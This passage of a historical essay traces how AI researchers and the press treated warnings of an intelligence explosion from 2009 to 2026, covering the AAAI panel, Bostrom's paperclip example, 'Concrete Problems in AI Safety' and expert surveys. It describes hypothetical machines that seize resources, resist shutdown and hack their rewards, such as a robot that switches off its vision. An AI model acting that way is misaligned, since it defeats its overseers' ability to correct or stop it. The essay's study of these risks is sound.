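This advice is weak because the report never gives the rationale. It contains no argument against Good's account of the intelligence explosion. The closest it comes is the remark about disappointing progress, which is a reason to expect an explosion later, not evidence that it won't happen. The advice is also in tension with the call for research into how likely an explosion was. It is reasonable to hold a low estimate and want a better one, but then the public should hear about both. In 2000 the British AI society had said that researchers refrained from long-term predictions, whereas the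 American panel made one and proposed publicizing it.

Most of the report is about nearer-term problems. The panel recommended work on privacy, on cooperation between people and machines, and on systems that can explain their reasoning and uncertainties. Members worried that malicious software might one day study a person for a long time and then act in secret. They also discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm, and how people would respond to machines that appear to care about them. Horvitz had recently demonstrated such a machine, whose on-screen face told a mother it was sorry to hear that her child had diarrhoea.

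Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil as perhaps the best source for the utopian version of the radical ideas. They cited *The Singularity Is Near*, along with a forthcoming film of the same title, as an example of what was giving non-experts a sense of urgency. They traced the fear of catastrophe to "popular novels and movies" about robots out of control. They did not mention Warwick, de Garis, Moravec or Vinge, so a reader could easily conclude that no academic had ever predicted disaster.

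The omission is weak evidence, since a professional society has good reason not to embarrass fellow academics by name. Warwick was also much better known in Britain, although Boden almost certainly knew of him. But if professors' warnings had been the field's main embarrassment, the chairs could have complained about "some academics" without naming anybody. Instead they complained about futurists, science fiction and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and bestselling author who was looking forward to the singularity.

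Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, criticized both the panel and Kurzweil for trying to calm the public. As examples, he quoted the panel's advice on outreach and Kurzweil's assurance that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us."

### McAllester's dissent

McAllester, who chaired the group on control, did not share the scepticism. Within days of the Times story, he discussed the singularity with Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who knew several of the panellists. Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, reported that McAllester would not commit to a date but thought machines could out-think humans within the next couple of decades and definitely would eventually.

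McAllester expected two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people could easily converse with computers. He thought people would notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion but starts earlier. Good began with a machine that far surpassed every human, whereas McAllester thought computers would need the chain reaction to do everything humans can.

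He considered the process dangerous as well as inevitable. By 2015 he had told the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review that self-improving machines would pose an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He made a more cautious argument to The New Yorker, saying he was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years: "That feels like hubris to me." This argument requires only that nobody can rule out a disaster with that much certainty, so it doesn't depend on his confidence that the chain reaction will come. The interim report offered no grounds for ruling out a disaster with that much certainty.

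Fortnow disagreed entirely with McAllester. He believed that people think in ways computers never can, and that there would never be a singularity. But he did not ridicule McAllester, and several readers attacked Fortnow instead. One compared him to the 19th-century chemists who believed nobody could ever make organic compounds in a laboratory. McAllester was a senior researcher whose colleagues had put him in charge of this subject, and nothing suggests that his opinion harmed him, though a student might have fared differently.

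Panellists also disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive, with guesses reportedly ranging from 20 years to 1,000. Barbara Grosz, a panellist from Harvard, summarised the study's findings in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), slides about a long-term project at Stanford University that grew out of the study. Her summary includes "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control and about utopian or dystopian futures, whereas the published report makes the panel sound more united.

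### "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man"

Panellists first presented their conclusions in public on 15 July 2009, at an international AI conference in Pasadena, California. The programme for the session, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists six speakers besides the two chairs. They include Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester.

The Times story appeared ten days later, before the interim report was out. Markoff wrote that the scientists were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Other reporters went further. Campbell (2009) opened *Smart machines*, a *New Scientist* article, with an invasion led by intelligent machines. Arlidge (2009), in *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots*, told readers of the London *Times* website about a "secret meeting" of worried researchers.

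| Subject | The New York Times, July | Arlidge, August | Horvitz and Selman, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' mood | Impressed and alarmed | Privately very worried | Enthusiastic and optimistic |
| Loss of human control | Some research might lead to it | Leading researchers warned of it | Sceptical that it would happen on a large scale |
| Superintelligence or a singularity | Generally discounted | Dismissed as fanciful | Sceptical overall |
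| Criminals using AI | A danger as soon as the systems exist | Already happening | No known cases |
| Limits on research | Under debate | The purpose of the meeting | None proposed |

All three accounts agree that the researchers did not expect a singularity. Both newspaper stories include this, but well below an alarming headline and opening. Markoff's talk of limits had a basis in the panel's terms of reference, which include guidelines for research, and he reported the idea of doing some work in a high-security laboratory. But someone who read only the first few paragraphs would have concluded that AI's leaders were frightened, a month before those leaders published advice on reassuring the public.

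Mitchell's remarks show how this happened. He told Markoff that he had gone to Asilomar thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the huge amounts of personal data that companies and others collect. He did not say he now agreed with them, but Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* used the quotation as evidence of an "ominous, cautious tone". It also quoted the investor Chris Dixon, whose account was closer to the interim report than the headline was. He said the AI researchers he knew were embarrassed by their lack of progress and were "not worried about too much".

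The reporters drew on a sober panel, a private meeting and some familiar films. Their stories raised much the same kind of alarm that Warwick and de Garis had raised years earlier, even without a professor predicting slavery or war.

Horvitz also told The New York Times that technologists were taking over the role of religion, and that their ideas had something in common with the Rapture. Rees had made the same comparison in 2003, and it is no stronger an argument coming from Horvitz. In the same interview, Horvitz said computer scientists must respond to the idea of superintelligent machines, so he evidently did not think the comparison settled the question.

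### Selman's change of mind

Selman told The New Yorker in 2015 that he recalled the panel's attitude as "This is interesting, but it's all academic" and "it's not going to happen." In his slides, he recalled a general sentiment that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. He added that the warnings of risk had come from outside AI, and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

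Selman said that about five years after the study, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He pointed to a series of events, and thought the most important was that machine perception was starting to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods of reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but for decades nothing could. Even Stanley, the car that won the desert race for Thrun's team, had driven "blind", as Selman put it. Once systems began to see and hear, researchers could apply those methods to the real world.

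Selman also credited deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He saw this as evidence for Moravec's view that hardware determines the pace of AI progress. Many AI researchers had abandoned neural networks, and Selman noted that nobody had predicted their success. The panel had therefore taken comfort partly from slow progress, just before progress sped up.

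### The arguments and the people who made them

There is some evidence that the panel judged the warnings by who made them. In a bracketed note, Selman mentions where the warnings came from and how they sounded but identifies no flaw in them. Horvitz spoke of the technorati and the Rapture. The report treats catastrophe as a worry of lay people, novelists and futurists, although Turing, Wiener and Good had all written about it and the panel's own terms of reference cite Good.

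But the members did review the earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and some of them asked for better definitions, which suggests they considered the idea worth discussing. The New Yorker also describes serious gaps in the idea. No one fully understood what intelligence is or whether it has an upper limit, and no programmer had written code that could substantially improve itself. A machine might need slow experience of the world as well as better software, and it might cripple itself by rewriting its own program. The article does not attribute these objections to particular panellists. They are good reasons to doubt the fourth step of Good's argument, where each machine designs a better one, but they do not make that step improbable enough to justify a campaign of reassurance.

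Selman's account of the later change is the best evidence on this question. If the panel had mainly disliked the people giving the warnings, better cameras and speech recognition should not have mattered much. But scientists naturally prefer to say that evidence changed their minds, and the subject had acquired more respectable advocates by the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Success in perception is also weak evidence about whether a machine would escape control, since it mainly suggests that capable machines might arrive sooner.

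The panel's scepticism therefore seems to have been largely a judgement about timing. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, had already suspected this in his reply to the report, which the chairs reprinted in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). He thought the scepticism reflected "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough. He warned that a breakthrough might come in the not so distant future, and that dismissing such scenarios could prove to be a historic mistake. Vinge's reply was friendlier than the report had been to people who talked about a singularity. He agreed with the panel about the value of software and hardware that help people and machines work together, and wrote that nobody need "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would become involved, mostly for happy reasons.

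The chairs still had not issued a final report when the reprint came out. A later presidential panel finished its report in March 2025. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), the report covers 17 topics, and the panel's members devoted the first of their video discussions to artificial general intelligence.

The advice to reassure people also had a practical motive. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opposition hardens, as it had over genetically modified food. One of the questions Grosz listed for the Stanford project was whether anxiety about losing control of machines might delay useful applications or even shut down important research. AI research had lost its funding before, so the field had reason to worry about this whether or not the warnings were sound.

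Selman wrote in his slides that researchers still had no consensus on what to do about human-level AI. He thought the most promising direction was to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate program to monitor it. The panel had recommended much the same research on verification in 2009, when most of its members thought nothing drastic would happen.

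## How later advocates set themselves apart, 2010 to 2016

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009. The invitation led him to write *The Singularity*, a long paper published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He thought an intelligence explosion ought to fascinate philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but noted that with few exceptions it did not. Most discussion of it had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation in California. He suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had perhaps put academics off.

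Chalmers offered this as a guess, in one sentence and without evidence. But he also wrote that Good's paper was largely unappreciated when it appeared, although Good was an eminent academic. The paper came out more than twenty years before *Mind Children*, so the neglect can't have begun with the dramatic predictions, but they may have prolonged it.

To make the idea easier to argue about, Chalmers set it out as premises.

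1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. He defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon" as within decades. Earlier writers had suggested decades, and he said that allowing centuries made the prediction conservative. He didn't trust extrapolations from hardware because he thought software was the bottleneck. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

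An opponent of this argument has to say which premise is false, as Chalmers intended. But nobody alive can prove his looser forecast of "within centuries" wrong, and it gives people little reason to hurry. The paper succeeded in attracting academics. McDermott, who had criticized Kurzweil's version in detail in 2006, commented on it, and the journal ran a symposium with 26 contributions, which Chalmers answered in a second article, also called *The Singularity*.

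### The Singularity Institute changes its name

Burden and colleagues recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI. In 1996 he had extrapolated hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but by the time Chalmers wrote, the web page with this forecast was labeled "obsolete".

The institute was by then presenting itself very differently. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) began with a list of disclaimers. The institute no longer claimed to know when an intelligence explosion would happen, and it did not see its job as predicting whether the result would be good or bad. It wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", and it left robot rebellions to science fiction. But the paper still warned that a broad range of AI designs could cause human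 extinction.

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute said that Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, had acquired the Singularity Summit the month before, and that it had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. Some supporters welcomed the change because the old name made strangers think of Kurzweil.

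The choice of the new name is more revealing. Researchers consulted by MIRI (2013) said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", so it copied the bland names of university centres. Such awkwardness about an employer's name would be a mild case of stigma, but the researchers were apparently talking about names in general. MIRI did not report that anyone had refused a job because of the word "singularity", and it said that staff and supporters liked the old name.

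The institute had also handed its training in rational thinking to another group and its conference to Singularity University, and it now planned to do only research. A month later, MIRI (2013) opened a new website and said the design reflected a shift away from "movement-building".

### A machine with a slightly wrong goal

The best-known example from these years came from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He imagined a superintelligent machine given the trivial task of making paperclips.

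1. People tell the machine to make as many paperclips as possible.
2. More paperclips require more metal, energy and factories. The machine therefore has a reason to take these things, even if people need them to live.
3. People who notice will try to switch the machine off. It would make fewer paperclips if they succeeded, so it has a reason to stop them.
4. The machine turns the earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory.

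The machine in Bostrom's paperclip example protects itself only because it can't make paperclips when it is off, not because it hates anybody. Warwick's machines had no adequate motive for enslaving people unless they had somehow acquired a goal of self-preservation. In Bostrom's example, self-preservation follows from an unrelated goal, and it would follow from many others. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described such tendencies in 2008 as "drives" that arise from pursuing almost any goal. Bostrom's example also doesn't depend on when the machine is built, and unlike de Garis's forecast, it involves no political parties or armies.

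The obvious repair is to ask for one million paperclips and then have the machine shut itself down. But the machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. Suppose that it starts with a doubt *d* and that each recount halves what remains:

*doubt after n recounts = d ÷ 2ⁿ*

This number gets very small but never reaches zero. If the machine cares only about being as sure as possible, another count always helps a little, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. An engineer could tell it to stop at 99.9% certainty, and Burden and colleagues accept that enough fixes might make this task safe. But they point out that nobody really cares about paperclips, and that an instruction to cure cancer could go wrong in many more ways.

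Wiener had made the basic point in 1960 with his bottle factory. Later writers explained why many different goals would lead a machine to seek resources and resist correction. They also found problems small enough for a mathematician to work on. For example, Nate Soares and colleagues studied a machine with an off switch. If the machine values being off too little, it will resist shutdown, and if it values being off too much, it will provoke people into switching it off. If its makers have it value being on and being off equally, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go very well.

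The argument still assumes that the machine is powerful enough to take what it needs, that it pursues its goal without limit, and that its makers fail to notice in time. Ben Garfinkel, whose objections Burden and colleagues summarise, compared the argument to one about aeroplane windows. Most combinations of open and closed windows leave at least one open, but engineers do not build airliners that way. Similarly, even if most possible goals are dangerous, engineers may avoid the dangerous ones, especially if weaker machines misbehave first. Garfinkel also noted that understanding what people mean is part of being intelligent. This is less reassuring, because a machine can understand an instruction and still pursue something else. His objections are a good reason to doubt that disaster is the normal result, but it remains plausible enough to study.

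Advocates in this period often expected human-level machines later than their critics might have guessed. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) said that its estimates were later than those of AI scientists, and denied that AI was generally progressing exponentially. It called for research to begin because, in its view, making such machines safe would take several decades, and it compared the problem to climate change. This argument needs at least a rough date, because preparation could wait if the machines were 500 years away. Advocates who had stopped predicting years therefore still had an interest in knowing what AI researchers expected.

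### Cambridge and the "robot uprising"

In the summer of 2011, the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that he had known of the intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone so successful in software. Tallinn was counting on that reaction, and later described exploiting his own "street cred" to get the argument a hearing, which he called a fairly uphill battle.

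Price, who was about to become a professor at Cambridge, introduced Tallinn there to Martin Rees. In 2003 Rees had put Vinge and Kurzweil on the "visionary fringe". In November 2012 Price, Tallinn and Rees announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, to examine technological dangers that might wipe out humanity.

Price told the Associated Press that people tended to regard the subject as a "flakey concern", and that he and his colleagues wanted to push it forward "in the respectable scientific community" (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*). He offered a restrained forecast that intelligence would escape "the constraints of biology" at some point in this century or the next. He worried about machines that were "not malicious" but whose interests did not include people.

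BBC News ran *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* above a picture of the Terminator. The article said the scientists thought it would be dangerous to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. Price had told the Associated Press only that dismissing "the concerns" was dangerous, and the BBC also printed his remark about machines without malice, which does not describe an uprising. HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon* referred to killer robots. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said the centre would "(believe it or not)" study a takeover "Terminator style". Hill, a Canadian columnist who had read the BBC's report, wrote in *Robot uprising to be studied* that three of the centre's four subjects were perfectly reasonable, but wondered whether the fourth, evidently the machines, was "mildly paranoid" or worse.

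Price and his colleagues chose their words carefully but got much the same headlines as the Asilomar panel had in 2009. Journalists referred to well-known films, so an academic could not escape the association with them just by avoiding Warwick's style.

Price's essay, which *The New York Times* published two months later, was less restrained than his interview. He used a furniture factory as his example instead of paperclips, and asked readers whether they would bet their grandchildren's lives that AI was safe. De Garis had also talked about his grandchildren. But Price admitted that he had no great expertise and had not seen a strong case for odds as bad as Tallinn's. He also mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who worried about designer bacteria and found the risk from AI comparatively far-fetched.

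Price suggested that people may avoid the subject because worrying about catastrophe has an image problem. He compared it to wearing a seat belt in a taxi, which many passengers don't do, out of optimism or a sense that "caution isn't cool". If he was right, some of the embarrassment would have existed even without any bad predictions about robots.

### A survey without the word "singularity"

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent experts a questionnaire asking what they expected. They reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), and explained that they needed to avoid terms that would associate the questionnaire with "certain groups or opinions". Their examples were "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and even "artificial intelligence". They also avoided "human-level intelligence", because they thought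 the notion generated resistance.

They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead, for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents by what year such a machine would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability, assuming science continued without major disruption. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans within two years of that point, and within thirty years of it. In the last main question, they asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

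| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
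| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

The overall figures misrepresent the field. More than two thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups, who had attended events that Müller or Bostrom helped organise. The artificial general intelligence group, which supplied 42% of the replies, had gathered because its members wanted to build such machines. The most cited authors are a better guide to established researchers, but only 29 of them answered. They still gave a bad or extremely bad outcome an average probability of about one in five, which is hard to reconcile with the "overall comfort of scientists" that the AAAI panel had wanted to publicise.

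Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at Müller's 2011 conference, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". He said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether other sceptics had avoided the questionnaire. They got three more answers, which were too few to tell.

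Nobody can tell whether the new term raised the response rate, because no group received a version with the old words. The neutral wording also had limits, since the letter to the most cited authors mentioned that Bostrom would use the results in a forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. But the choice of words is good evidence that in 2012 the two men expected some experts to react to the vocabulary before considering the question.

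Forty years earlier, the AI researcher Donald Michie had apparently not felt this need. In a 1972 poll, he asked computer scientists directly about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others called it "substantial".

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

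Bostrom's book came out in 2014. That year Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", as the Financial Times reported in a profile of Bostrom, and Elon Musk compared AI research to summoning a demon. Some AI experts accused Bostrom of alarmism. An Oxford academic who had worked with him told the newspaper that runaway superintelligence would not make a list of the ten worst threats, but did not want to criticise him publicly and asked to remain anonymous, perhaps only out of courtesy to a colleague.

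The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped found, invited leading AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. To let people speak candidly, the organisers barred journalists and let nobody repeat a participant's remarks without permission. The Asilomar meeting had also been private, but its chairs had let newspapers describe it before its report appeared. This time, an open letter whose wording the organisers controlled came out within days.

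The letter, titled "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", praised recent progress in areas such as speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, and said that eradicating disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". It recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim in words few people could oppose: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and referred to danger only in a call to avoid "potential pitfalls".

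Thousands of people signed the letter, including Hawking, Musk and many prominent AI researchers. Among them were Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, and Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, who thought little of the idea that machines might take over. The wording was mild enough for skeptics like LeCun to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many researchers feared a catastrophe. A few days later Musk, who had likened developing AI to summoning a demon, gave the institute $10 million for the kind of research the letter called for.

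A longer document that accompanied the letter was more explicit. Besides jobs, law and computer security, it covered the problem at the centre of the paperclip story, explaining in engineering terms that a system pursuing a task might try to prevent people from switching it off or giving it a different task.

David Krueger, then a master's student in machine learning at the University of Montreal, read the document closely and was disappointed. He emailed his research group that it failed to convey how urgent the problem was, and guessed that this was deliberate, to win broader support. The document showed him how little anyone yet understood the risks, and he concluded that researchers should radically refocus their work on them rather than just do some more research. His email is useful evidence because he wrote it at the time and agreed with the people whose caution he was criticising.

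### Broken vases

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They noted that public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong objective. But in their opinion, "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They added that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise, as some critics had complained.

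"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used a cleaning robot as its main example. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase in the way, because the reward does not account for the vase. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision instead of cleaning. The paper called these problems negative side effects and reward hacking. It described three others: how to supervise a machine when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, how to let it explore without doing damage, and how to make it behave sensibly in conditions unlike its training.

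"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. The robot has the same fault as Bostrom's paperclip machine, in that its stated goal leaves out something its owner cares about. But a student could simulate the robot, count the broken vases and test whether a new method reduced them, without having to defend any opinion about superintelligence. A referee could still reject the work as bad, but would have no reason to ridicule the topic.

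The household example leaves out the frightening part of the argument. When a robot breaks a vase, its owner can switch the robot off and repair it. The paperclip machine causes a catastrophe because it becomes able to prevent this, and studying household accidents cannot establish whether a real machine would. Researchers could therefore accept everything in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and still consider human extinction a silly subject. The paper did not hide the larger worry, since it cited Bostrom's book, but it left readers free to ignore that worry.

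### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the larger worry was getting far too much attention. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 Fellows who replied (41%), none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

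Etzioni published these figures that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added the two largest groups and concluded that 92.5% considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. Grouping the answers differently, one could also report that three quarters of the Fellows expected superintelligence to arrive.

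The survey had no question about whether superintelligence would be a threat, so it could not support the headline. Its results also did not contradict Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, in which the most cited authors gave 2050 as their median year for high-level machine intelligence and an even chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within thirty years after that. Someone with those views in 2016 would have ticked "more than 25 years", as most of the Fellows did. That answer covers both 2045 and 3000, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to start work.

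Some Fellows added comments. One expected superintelligence to take "way, way, way more than 25 years", probably centuries, but thought it would come. Another called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" whose institute existed to find threats to humanity, and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI. Etzioni printed this attack on Bostrom's motives without naming its author. It shows that at least one senior researcher still treated concern about superintelligence as a mark against the person who expressed it, even when that person had claimed no date and imagined no hostile robots.

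Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that *Superintelligence* was influential because it explained how a superintelligent machine might do harm, and that Etzioni had not addressed this explanation. Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and Russell had answered the survey with "more than 25 years". They also objected to the personal attack on Bostrom.

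Their main point is right, but advocates had helped start this dispute. Müller and Bostrom had published median dates and used them to argue for research "before it is too late", so a critic could fairly reply with dates of his own. Etzioni was also closer to Bostrom than his article suggested. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, though neither urgent nor imminent. The two sides disagreed mostly about how much of that time people would need to prepare.

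### Machine learning departments

Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013 worried about human extinction and unsure how people would react. By his later account, a fellow student asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, and Krueger said he expected it to eat the earth. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He concluded that his colleagues had no secret argument against the danger and had not thought much about it.

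Krueger recalled that almost all AI researchers found Bostrom's book annoying and regarded it as ignorant speculation, but that after it came out they had to discuss the subject to defend themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, said at first that fears about AI came from reading too much science fiction. When Bengio sent the group an article critical of the Puerto Rico letter, Krueger's reply started an exchange of 66 emails, of which Krueger wrote 21 and Bengio 11.

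Krueger remembered being openly mocked in these years and called crazy. He is an advocate looking back after a decade, and others in the group might remember more argument than laughter. His career also suffered no obvious damage. He had voiced an unpopular opinion to one of the most important people in his field, who wrote back eleven times. But he had kept quiet at first because he did not know what would happen, and a more timid student might have stayed quiet.

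Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who could not be called an outsider to AI, began speaking publicly about the risk in 2013. Krueger was excited and had some hope that attitudes were about to change, but people in his circle dismissed Russell as a researcher of "GOFAI", or "good old-fashioned AI", the kind built before machine learning took over. The dismissal was unfair, because a machine that learns from data can also learn to pursue the wrong goal. It also had nothing to do with robots, the singularity or anyone's failed predictions. The deep learning researchers had been underdogs for years, their methods had just begun to work, and they did not want to hear a warning from someone they considered to be on the losing side.

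By 2016, after "Concrete Problems" and the first safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference, the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When Krueger told a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, the stranger would say that this sounded cool and then describe their own work on computer vision.

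## What happened to the stigma, 2016 to 2026

In September 2016 a panel of experts published the first report of Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, a long-term study that had grown out of AAAI's 2009 panel. The experts found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and contrasted this with "fantastic predictions" in the popular press. They wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, or was likely to in the near future. Like the 2009 panel, they were making a judgement about timing, and they associated the alarm with the press rather than with any academic.

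In 2026, some of the most eminent people in the field urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. It is harder to tell whether researchers still suffer professionally for raising the subject, because surveys cover how dangerous researchers think AI is, not what happens to those who say it is dangerous.

### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley that studies AI forecasts, has run the longest series of surveys. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions in that round were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. One question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column of the table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, thought there was a 50% chance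 of this.

| Answers collected | Venues | Replies | Response rate | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts collected the newest round of answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, notes that 1,580 replies remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

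The series also includes a question about catastrophe. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 2023 round asked how likely it was that progress in AI would one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

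Opinion moved much less than the doubling of the median suggests. AI Impacts pooled the 2024 answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of respondents had given a probability of at least 10%. If a few in every hundred had given a slightly lower figure, the median would have stayed below 10%. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that survey answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2024 round, researchers asked when every occupation could be automated gave 2098, 56 years later than the date their colleagues gave for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. The two dates can hardly both be right. Answers also depend on who responds. At the public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a similar question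 about extinction was about 50% before the speakers had begun. If worried researchers were much more willing than others to fill in the AI Impacts questionnaire, then with a response rate of 10% they could have raised the figures considerably.

About half of the researchers who replied to the survey put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 10% or more. Critics have objected that training neural networks doesn't give anyone special knowledge of human extinction, which is a good reason not to treat the 10% as a measurement of the danger. The objection matters less here, because the survey is still evidence of what researchers think.

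A much larger survey seems to point the other way, but the two findings are compatible. In autumn 2025 a team at University College London reported on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers about their worries. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered that the survey "suggests not". A researcher can give extinction a 5% or 10% probability when a questionnaire requires a number, and still worry more from day to day about other harms.

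Smaller studies questioned people closer to the subject. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe risks, though academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies. Krueger had been warning of the danger since he was a student, and 25 interviews are too few to represent the field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected estimates from 272 experts, but they were chosen for their work on AI's harms, so the results are weak evidence of what AI academics in general think.

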